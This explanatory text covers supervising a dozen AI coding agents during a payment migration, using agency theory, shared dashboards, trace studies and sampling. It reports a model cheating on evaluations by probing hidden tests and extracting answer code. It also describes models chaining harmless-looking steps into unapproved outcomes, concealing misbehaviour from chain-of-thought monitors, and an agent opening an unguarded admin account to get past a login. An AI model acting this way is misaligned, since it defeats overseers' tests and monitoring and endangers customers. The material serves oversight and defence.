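Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. A break-in is evidence about the precautions, so it makes sense for the householder to pay a fixed part of any claim. The size of the loss adds no evidence, so the insurer should cover the rest.

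A signal can also help without describing the worker's effort. Holmström's original paper on the subject, *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine may also stop because of a component he doesn't control. Finding out which component failed leads to a better contract, because it separates bad work from bad luck. In the migration, a note that the payment company's test server was down would do the same for a failed test, as would the fact that nine of the 12 agents failed in the same hour.

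The principle explains why the file record is useful when an agent may have copied the answers. Suppose one agent in 20 cheats, and all the cheating agents and 95% of the honest ones pass the test. The chance that an agent that passed had cheated is still about 5%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing about whether it cheated. Now suppose 80% of the cheating agents and 2% of the honest ones opened the file of correct charges. If an agent passed and also opened the file, the chance that it cheated is about 69%. The record is imperfect and doesn't measure the quality of the code, but a program can search it in seconds.

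In Holmström's model, even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing. Real checks cost something, and the theory gives little help in deciding how much to spend on them. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) point out in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* that the benefit of a more precise signal is hard to quantify because economists typically can't solve for the best contract.

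Holmström's 1979 paper also suggests saving money by investigating only after a bad result. This helps to catch laziness, which tends to produce bad results, but it is a poor way to catch cheats, whose results look perfect. The engineer should therefore also investigate some of the work that passes, such as a complicated service that matched every order on the first attempt after three minutes' work.

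### What happens to the work nobody measures

Most jobs have more than one part. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Their model shows when that danger outweighs the benefit. If an employer can measure one task but not the other, the best rate of bonus on the measured task is proportional to

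*B*₁ − *k* · *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The number *k* is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If measured effort is worth 10 per unit, unmeasured effort is worth 20 and *k* is one half, the expression equals zero and the employer should pay no bonus. This result lets Holmström and Milgrom explain fixed wages in jobs with good, objective measures of output. Holmström's lecture cites the US bank Wells Fargo as a warning, because its bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

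In *Agency Theory: An Assessment and Review* (1989), the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt used this kind of theory to predict when employers would reward outcomes and when they would reward behaviour. She expected them to rely more on outcomes when outcomes are easy to measure or when the worker's goals conflict with the employer's. She expected them to rely more on behaviour when they can specify the right behaviour in advance, when they have good information about what workers do, or when outcomes depend heavily on luck.

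Several assumptions behind these results fail for AI agents. A coding agent earns no wage, so a bonus can't motivate it. It may still neglect whatever nobody measures, because developers train models to score well on stated objectives. A model can learn to exploit gaps between the score and what its developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which models adjusted their behaviour to the test they were taking.

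The purpose of a check changes too. In Holmström's model, the employer can predict how hard the worker will try under a given contract, so the check gives the worker an incentive but teaches the employer nothing about effort. A check may not give a coding agent any incentive, especially if each job starts with a fresh copy that has no memory of what happened to the last one. The engineer checks mainly to find out what the agent did.

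Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk, because such a worker can in effect rent the business for a fixed sum and bear every gain and loss. The result doesn't apply to a coding agent, which has no money to repay customers it has charged twice.

Eisenhardt expected conflicting goals to favour outcome-based pay, because such pay brings the worker's goals closer to the employer's. This prediction probably reverses for agents that aren't paid, since an overseer who suspects that an agent is pursuing a different goal has reason to examine how it does its work. The warning that unmeasured work gets neglected is still a good one, because it requires only that the agent respond to what somebody measures.

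### One model and three scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into the problem of identical passes in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tests a model on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

An 11-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can run continuously for 11 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) says that it also isn't the time an agent can safely go unattended, that the tasks used to measure it are cleaner than most real work, and that many uses need far better than 50% success. The engineer therefore couldn't use the horizon in place of the agents' 30-minute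 neglect time.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did both. In one case it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

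| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would also have inflated all three estimates.

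METR warns that none of the numbers is a robust measurement of what the model can do. Apart from the cheating, the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

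The case is strong evidence that a raw success rate can mislead, though it doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. METR's tests have hidden answers and automatic scoring, which give a model more to exploit than many office tasks do. The migration has both features too. If 380 of the 400 services pass but 40 of those passes come from stored answers, the engineer would report 95% success when only 85% of the services work.

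Reading logs is one remedy, but improving the outcome check often takes less work. The engineer can keep the correct charges on a machine that the agents can't reach, test each service with orders they have never seen, and return only a pass or fail. The feedback should be limited because GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR also believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the engineer should tell the agents that a service must calculate its charges, not look them up.

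### Results that come late or hide something

Even a good outcome check is of little use if the outcome arrives too late. Some of the company's customers pay once a year, so a fault in the renewal code might not affect a bill until next spring, long after the agents have moved every service and a day of live use has gone smoothly.

In Holmström's theory, late information should count, and he argues that executives should wait longer to sell their share options so that later results affect their pay. This works on an executive who still has money at stake. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose lowering an agent's reputation score when an error is found long afterwards. That would help the next supervisor choose an agent, but a customer who has already paid twice would get no benefit from it.

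The engineer can get some late results early. Running the service in a test environment with the date set a year ahead would produce the renewals in an afternoon. This is still an outcome check, but it checks an intermediate result. If the renewals can't be simulated, for example because they depend on how customers' banks will behave, then before the service goes live someone should examine the renewal code and how the agent tested it.

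Other results are available immediately, but nobody can score them reliably. The company wants code that its own staff can maintain, and two experienced developers might disagree about whether a service meets that standard. Tomašev and colleagues expect tasks with subjective standards to need a person to supply the preferences and give repeated feedback. A process check wouldn't help much, because the agent's log doesn't show whether its code is readable, so a developer has to read the code.

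Side effects are a better reason to look at the work. Suppose a login page blocks an agent's test, so the agent creates a new administrator account, finishes the test and leaves the account open. All six checks pass, but the open account leaves an unguarded way into the company's payment system. For this reason, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that task success alone doesn't show that an agent is reliable. In live software, a small mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or leave a faulty setting in place, and the relevant information may be hidden or out of date when the agent acts.

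The type of action affects how easy such damage is to find. Chen and colleagues note that a typed command often leaves a clearer record than a mouse click, though one command can also do more harm. The engineer could require the agents to create accounts only through a logged command, then have a program list every account that still exists when a job ends. The program should get this list from the system, not from the agents. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence other than the model's own report can establish its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. An agent's statement that it cleaned up afterwards does not meet that standard.

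### The limits of watching the work

The engineer can't read 40,000 actions, so most process checks need an automatic reviewer. Even if an accurate reviewer flagged only 1% of the actions and each flag took 5 minutes to settle, the engineer would spend more than 33 hours on flags. Constant flags would also wear down the engineer's attention, as permission prompts do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend asking for more human attention only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

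A reviewer that judges each action separately can also miss what the actions do together. For example, an agent might get around a limit by reading a list of test accounts, changing an account's settings and running a test, each of which is harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this weakness in safeguards for a model that worked alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but led to outcomes nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

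OpenAI then recreated a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI chose the situations and judged the severity itself, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions the second time. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted people more than necessary, and OpenAI has continued to adjust it. For the migration, it probably makes sense to review each service as a whole, from start to finish, because a workaround would be visible at that level.

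Privacy also limits how fully an agent's work can be checked. A complete record would include whatever the agent read, so a log meant to protect customers could contain their names and card details. The engineer would then have a second system to protect, and the log might fail the fourth check. The simplest solution is to remove sensitive fields before storing the log. When even the supervisor may not see the data, Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. These proofs add delay and require more computing power.

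Stated reasoning is easier to read than a log, but it is less reliable evidence. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written thoughts don't always match what produced its answer, and people aren't good at spotting the difference. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. He warns that explanations can be shaped to win approval. The same risk applies to the work itself, because the agent may check it against what its supervisor is likely to accept and lose sight of the task. He recommends that agents list what they did not verify in every completion report. An entry such as "I did not test refunds on orders older than a year" gives the engineer something specific to look into, though the engineer still has to confirm that the list is complete.

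Stated reasoning may be even less useful with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that its reasoning was a poorer guide for detecting misbehaviour. The model had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model hides things in normal use.

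The same document reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The two findings are hard to interpret together, because flags could fall if the model misbehaves less or if its misbehaviour is less visible. METR anticipated this problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far less of it. OpenAI's explanation is that training improved the model. This is plausible, and several of the company's other tests support it, but outsiders can't confirm it from the number of flags.

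OpenAI still thinks monitoring is worthwhile. It monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power, but it acknowledges that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Similarly, an engineer supervising agents in everyday work should act on any problem found in their reasoning, but learns rather little when the reasoning looks clean and should then rely on records of actions and independent tests.

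### Matching the check to the task

As with permissions, the engineer should consider reversibility first and examine irreversible work before it takes effect. For reversible work, the engineer should next consider whether a test can measure the result and whether the answer will arrive in time to be useful. How much effort checking takes then determines whether the engineer can check every service or only some.

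| Task | Can the engineer undo it? | When does the result show? | Can a test measure it? | Cost of checking | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one-off card payments | The code within minutes, but wrong charges only by refund | Within minutes, in the test environment | Yes, to the cent | Low once the test exists | The result for every service, plus an automatic search of the log for access to the answers |
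| Moving annual renewals | The same | Up to a year later | Yes, but late | Moderate, because someone must build a test with a later date | Simulated renewals and the renewal code before release, then the first real renewals |
| Deleting old payment records | Only from a backup | Perhaps months later, when someone needs a record | Poorly, because a count doesn't show whether anyone needed the records | A few minutes per deletion | The list of records and the backup, before the agent deletes anything |
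| Making the new code easy to maintain | Yes | When staff first have to change it | No | High, because a developer must read the code | The code itself, for some of the services |

The engineer can sometimes change a task's place in the table with less work than checking it would take. If the company hides deleted records for 90 days before erasing them, a mistaken deletion can be undone during that time. The engineer could then let the agents delete records without approval and look for complaints or failed refunds before the 90 days run out. That would still miss the mistaken deletion of a record that nobody needs until the annual audit.

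## Building a shared picture of what the agents are doing

Once the 12 agents are working, the engineer receives test results, logs and questions from 12 places. A terminal window for each agent is a poor way to follow them. In *A conversation about agentic AI, trust, margins of error, interfaces*, Adomaitis describes a colleague at the Swedish research institute RISE who can have seven agent terminals open at once. The terminals print text as it arrives, but they don't show how far each agent has got or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

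A shared picture is a single, current account of goals, tasks, progress and problems that both the engineer and the agents use. If one agent finds that the new library rounds partial refunds differently, it can record this there. The next agent to work on refunds then doesn't have to rediscover it or ask the engineer.

### The common operational picture and situation awareness

Armies have long kept a shared picture of this kind, known as a common operational picture. It is a single display, shared by several headquarters, of the facts that matter to an operation, such as where friendly and enemy troops are and which bridges still stand. Staff officers used to draw it on maps with standard symbols, and command software now updates it. A unit that sees a bridge has gone can choose another route without waiting for orders, and its neighbours can see why. This makes mission command easier, because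 units know the aim from the commander's intent and can see from the picture what has changed since the commander wrote that intent.

But people can have a good display and still misunderstand the situation. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: seeing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. Suppose agent 9 has changed no files for 90 minutes. The person overseeing it has to notice this, work out that the agent is waiting for a test that will never finish, and realise that another service depends on the agent's work and will miss tonight's release. A screen can easily show that the files haven't changed, but understanding and anticipation depend much more on what the person already knows.

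Two people can therefore look at the same information and reach different conclusions. In Shattuck and Woods's study, a commander and a subordinate sometimes took "delay" in the same order to mean different things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar disagreement among people using a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Three of them noticed that ticket prices varied by day. All three read the price list correctly but interpreted the question differently, so one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

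In the migration, "finished" is the word most likely to cause this trouble. An agent might use it after submitting its change, the engineer after the service has passed all six checks, and a colleague in customer support after a month without complaints. The engineer should write one definition into the shared picture and ask a colleague to explain a few entries aloud, much as in a read-back.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

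As an agent becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice when it needs help and less able to step in. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this the automation conundrum and reviews a possible remedy, making the agent more transparent. In this research, an agent is transparent if its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

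Many of these displays follow a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, whose levels resemble Endsley's. In one experiment, the display for an autonomous member of an infantry squad showed the agent's current resources, its priorities in following the squad, and the expected effect on its future resources. It also showed how uncertain this information was.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 controlled experiments, just over half of them military. Transparency tended to improve people's situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when they responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Whether it helped, and by how much, varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display combined the new information with the old. Two earlier reviews discussed in the paper found less consistent results, and in one of them more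 transparency did not reliably improve performance.

Supervising several vehicles is the closest of these tasks to the engineer's job. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, researchers at the University of Western Australia had 73 students decide, for each of 150 missions, which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. They based the sample size on their earlier experiments, in which greater transparency had made people's use of the automation more accurate by 0.43 standard deviations, which they class as a small to medium effect. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two further studies in which transparency improved performance without necessarily increasing workload. Transparency also raised trust in the agents, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. That may be good, because a supervisor who learns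 that an agent is uncertain should sometimes trust it less.

These experiments support showing reasons and forecasts as well as current status, but they are a weaker guide to how much detail an engineer needs. In each mission, a student made one short decision between two vehicles, and that decision had a best answer. An engineer has to follow work that lasts for days, and an agent can write several pages of plausible reasons for a single change.

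### A screen for the migration

The engineer's screen should start with the intent, in two or three lines, and the date it last changed. If the engineer makes speed a higher priority on Tuesday, an agent still using Monday's priorities could make a reasonable but outdated choice. Below the intent, the screen should show each agent's task and any other task it is waiting for. It should show progress as checks passed, because an agent's claim to be "80% done" could mean almost anything. It should also list the questions agents have asked, how long they have waited for answers, and what they have assumed or left untested. Every entry should have a time and a source.

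Partway through the job, at 14:10, the top of the screen might read: "Customers keep paying as easily as now. Correct charges first, then uninterrupted service, then the deadline. Last changed Tuesday, 09:15." The next line counts the 400 services: 120 have passed all six checks, 14 are in their day of live use, 12 are with an agent and 254 have not started. The work in progress appears below that.

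| Agent and service | Agent's report | Independent measurement | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 7, refunds | Asks whether to refund old orders through the old library (14:04) | All tests on new orders pass (13:55) | Answer, because another service is waiting for this one |
| Agent 9, invoices | "Running tests" (12:40) | No file changed and no test completed since 12:41 | Find out whether it is stuck |
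| Agent 11, annual plans | Did not test renewals on expired cards (13:58) | All simulated renewals match (14:06) | Decide whether someone must test this before release |
| Agent 3, gift cards | "Finished, all tests pass" (14:02) | 1,000 of 1,000 charges match (13:50), but no record of the test that cuts the connection | Nothing yet, because the test system will run the missing test |
| Eight other agents | Working | New results in the past 30 minutes, no failures | Nothing |

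The rows are ordered by how much the engineer's attention is needed, so agent 3 is below agents 9 and 11 even though it reported more recently. The eight agents with no known problem share one row, which the engineer can open.

A record of what the engineer has already looked at would help them find their place after an interruption. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a display for supervising four drones. The display sorted events into an urgent tab and a solved tab, and marked each event "reviewed" once the participant had clicked on it, though this mark shows only that somebody opened the event.

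The agents should be able to read the whole shared picture but write only to their own column. Otherwise an agent could, by mistake or to pass a check, change the measurements the engineer uses to judge it. When the engineer answers agent 7's question about refunds, the answer should also go into the shared picture, because other agents will probably have the same question.

### Keeping claims apart from measurements

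The table includes the two middle columns because an agent's report can be wrong even when the agent has nothing to gain from the error. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin's sessions, an agent ordering a pizza added side dishes to the cart. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart in the browser held only two.

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds this separation into a progress bar. One coding agent drafts a project's goal and a weighted checklist, which people can inspect. The agents that do the work then submit a short "receipt" for each result, listing what they counted, the files that support it, any obstacle and the next step. The tool accepts a receipt only if it refers to items on the current checklist and the files are inside the project and match their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's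 contents, which changes if anybody edits the file. The dark part of the bar shows progress supported by receipts, and a lighter part shows an agent's earlier estimate, with its date.

In the paper's simulated example, a set of 30 test runs makes up 30% of a project. A receipt raises the number of completed runs from 17 to 23, so the project gains six percentage points, from 58.4% to 64.4%. A user can trace that gain back to the files.

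Weighting also prevents a misleading total. In one of the team's real hardware projects, all 30 component checks had passed, so a progress bar that counted only those checks would have been full. The weighted bar stood at 25% because integration and configuration were unfinished and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests.

However, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the agent submitted. If the agent miscounted or wrote a false log, the receipt would still be valid. In the migration, the engineer can avoid this problem by having the test system write the results instead of the agent. Other evidence for the tool is also thin so far. About 30 people in the team's lab use it, and a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table is only planned.

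A true entry can also become stale. One sign is an old time next to an active status, as with agent 9. Another is a change in something the entry depends on. When a linked file changes, Ye's tool keeps the last valid value and flags the project. The migration needs the same rule for the payment library. If the library's maker releases an update on Thursday, the 120 services that passed on Wednesday were tested with the old version, and the screen should mark them for retesting. The screen should also show when information is missing, since a grey box labelled "no result since 12:41" is much safer than a green one that nobody has updated.

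### ParallelPilot

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test of a shared picture for coding agents. In June 2026, they interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers from their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. One had run an agent on one screen, then returned to another screen and could not remember or find the instructions they had given the agent there.

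The interviews revealed five practices, which the researchers call PILOT: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Participants planned which tasks could run together and prepared the background each agent needed. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. Seven kept text files of decisions and results, partly to give to the next session. To observe the agents, ten arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance. Triage meant deciding which agent needed attention, usually because it had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. Even with these habits, participants often came back to an agent and found it had been waiting for an answer.

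The tool supports all five practices. A user pastes in a list of tasks, and an AI model finds those that depend on one another or would change the same file, then proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger saves each session in full and produces a medium-length history and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows each task as a card that blinks when an agent asks a question, fails or goes quiet. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card prompts the user to confirm the result before the task counts as done.

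In August, 16 developers tried it. Each spent 20 minutes on one small software project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. The researchers varied which came first and which project was done with the tool. Each project had six tickets (written requests for a feature or a fix), including two that changed the same file and two where one depended on the other. Without the tool, participants could still open several sessions, make plans with the coding assistant and keep notes.

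| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
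| Knowing what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trust in the output (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

Ticket throughput rose by 63%, and participants reported that keeping track of agents took much less effort. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup. But nine saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, while four favored the tool and three favored their usual setup.

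The results show that keeping up with agents is different from controlling them. A developer can see from a blinking card that an agent has stopped, but to redirect it, they have to know what it tried, why that was wrong and what would work better, which usually means reading the code. In Endsley's terms, the tool helped developers see what was happening much more than it helped them understand it. Long and colleagues also found that the tool removed some of the work through which people had learned the details. Two participants said that switching between sessions by hand had forced them to rebuild their memory of what each agent was doing. Another felt that the tool made them more likely to keep moving forward and less likely to ask follow-up questions.

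The tool may still have an effect on control. The average rose slightly, and a study of 16 people could easily have missed a modest improvement. The study may also have understated the gain in throughput. Most participants completed all six tickets with the tool and had nothing left to do, and six of the eight people who used the tool first applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it.

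However, participants didn't have to review any code. The researchers confirmed that the reported tickets corresponded to real changes, but they did not measure how accurately people verified the work, so the extra tickets may include extra mistakes. They also tested the tool only as a whole, so much of the gain may come from the AI-written plan and little from the dashboard.

This is a good reason to build the screen for the migration, but not to reduce the checks. The researchers recommend a short path from a summary back to the evidence, so each entry on the engineer's screen should open the code change and test result behind it, not another summary.

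### How people judge an agent's trace

The other experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people do once they reach that evidence. Participants used a trace, the record of an agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots, to decide whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

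In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace while running three tasks at once. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. Ten of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question were wrong. In the most common error, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed it three times.

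The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, marking those the agent had met. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. Process checks can therefore miss errors, because a sensible list of steps can include one that the agent carried out badly.

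The researchers then built a display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new display for the other four.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though with so few cases this could be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

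The last result is the most worrying, and the design may explain it. The researchers prepared the requirements and marks by hand, but they based the marks on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks added to people's false confidence. The same could happen in the migration if the screen turned an agent's "all tests pass" into six green ticks, so a tick should appear only when the test system has recorded a pass.

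The study was small, and its tasks involved looking up facts on the web, which participants could often do themselves. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a clearer trace alone helps people find more errors.

### Too much detail

No engineer could read 12 full traces. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced between 34 and 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. If 12 agents wrote continuously, they would produce text roughly 75 to 105 times as fast as the engineer could read. Agents often pause to run tests, so the real ratio is lower, but still too high for the engineer to keep up.

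You can tell a screen is overloaded when engineers scroll to the end of each log, open the same two or three panels and learn about failures from colleagues. Shortening the text helps only up to a point, because a summary can leave out the one step that went wrong. It is usually better to move the detail off the main screen and keep it one click away from the check it concerns.

Grouping agents also makes them easier to follow. In the experiment behind *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators found three drones fairly manageable but had more trouble with more than six. The system let them put drones into teams and direct each team's behaviour without handling every drone separately. The engineer could likewise put 60 similar subscription services on one row. A good average can hide one bad service, so any service that fails a check should move to its own row.

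### When visibility leads to micromanagement

A good picture can also tempt the supervisor to take back decisions they delegated. Radio had this effect in German divisions in the Second World War, and modern data feeds may have a stronger one. *Mission Command*, a list of officers' papers from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), summarises a 2025 thesis on this problem by Major Salvatore Corrado. Corrado argues that senior leaders with plenty of live data struggle not to micromanage. They feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, which erodes trust and leaves subordinates less prepared to decide for themselves. In another paper on the list, Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that mission command could give way to speed and efficiency once senior commanders have the same information as the people at the front.

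Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald is more hopeful in a thesis on the same list. He argues that a common picture helps subordinates act independently because they know what everyone else is doing. Both effects seem plausible, and which one occurs probably depends on how senior commanders use the picture. But the papers rely on doctrine and experience, and T2COM cites no measurements of how often either effect happens.

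Part of Corrado's argument doesn't apply to coding agents, because they don't lose confidence when someone overrules them. Overruling them still takes the engineer's time, though. There may also be a good reason for an odd-looking step, such as deleting a test file that the agent is about to replace, and an engineer who interrupts at that moment can create a problem.

Requiring perfection at every step can slow agents down too. Adomaitis describes an experiment in which a group of agents spent two weeks building a software product with little human involvement. When every intermediate result had to pass validation perfectly before the next step, the agents got stuck in loops. They made progress only once they could continue with code that was good enough and repair it later. This is one anecdote, and that looser standard would not be acceptable for a live payment service, but it suits work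 in a sandbox.

The engineer can spot micromanagement in their own messages. They have gone back to directing the work if they increasingly tell agents which function to write and seldom mention what the service must do, or if most of their interruptions come when no check has failed and no limit is at risk. They can correct this by keeping the live stream of commands off the main screen, or by noting a reason for every interruption, such as a failed check, a limit at risk, a question or an overdue result. An interruption for none of these reasons may still be justified, because the engineer may have noticed something that no check covers. They should then add it to the intent or the checks so that all 12 agents can use it.

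Frequent interruptions also distort the record the engineer later uses to decide how much autonomy to give each agent. If the engineer guided an agent through 20 of its 60 clean releases, only the other 40 show how well it works alone.

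## Deciding which results to inspect

The six checks miss faults like the wrong company name on a bank statement. To find such a fault, the engineer has to inspect the finished service, which means opening it, reading the change and trying a few payments with the stated purpose in mind. At 5 minutes each, inspecting all 400 services would take more than 33 hours, so the engineer has to choose some of them and infer what the rest are like.

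In the calculations below, a service is bad if it passed all six checks but still departs from the intent. The calculations assume that an inspection always exposes a bad service. People sometimes miss faults, so the true figures are somewhat worse.

### What a random sample can establish

In a random sample, every service has the same chance of inspection. A program should draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that neither they nor the engineer can influence which services it contains.

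Suppose 4 of the 400 services are bad and the engineer inspects *n*. The engineer sees no bad result only if all four are among the 400 − *n* uninspected services. The chance that the first one is there is (400 − *n*)/400. If it is, the chance for the second is (399 − *n*)/399, and so on. The chance of seeing no bad result is therefore

(400 − *n*)/400 × (399 − *n*)/399 × (398 − *n*)/398 × (397 − *n*)/397

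The chance of missing all four is 5.01% with 210 inspections and 4.90% with 211, so the engineer needs 211 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same method gives the other rows below.

| Bad services among 400 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 31.7 hours |
| 4 | 211 | 17.6 hours |
| 20 | 55 | 4.6 hours |
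| 100 | 11 | 0.9 hours |

Random sampling can reveal a widespread problem with few checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes spot checks on whether people still understand research that AI helped to produce. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of exposing a problem that affects a quarter of the work. The same 17 audits would have only about a 16% chance of exposing a problem that affected 1% of the work.

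Finding one bad service is also much easier than finding them all. After 211 inspections, the engineer would have found two of the four on average, with about an 8% chance of having found all four. Raising that chance to 95% would take 395 inspections. The sample is still useful if the four share a cause, because the engineer can search the other services for it. If each has a different cause, finding one does little to help find the others.

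Sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe faults because the number of inspections needed depends on how common a fault is, not on how much harm it does. If one of the 400 services leaks card numbers, the engineer needs 380 inspections to be 95% sure of finding it, the same number needed to find one service with a misspelled receipt. The engineer should deal with such faults through access controls, a test on all 400 services, or approval before release. It is also easy to read too much into a clean sample. Even if 55 inspections find nothing, as many as 19 services could plausibly be bad.

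### Giving risky services more inspections

The engineer usually knows something about where faults are likely. Suppose there are 300 simple services, of which about 1% are bad, and 100 complicated ones, of which about 10% are bad. To find as many faults as possible, the engineer should inspect the complicated services first, because each inspection is about ten times as likely to find a bad one.

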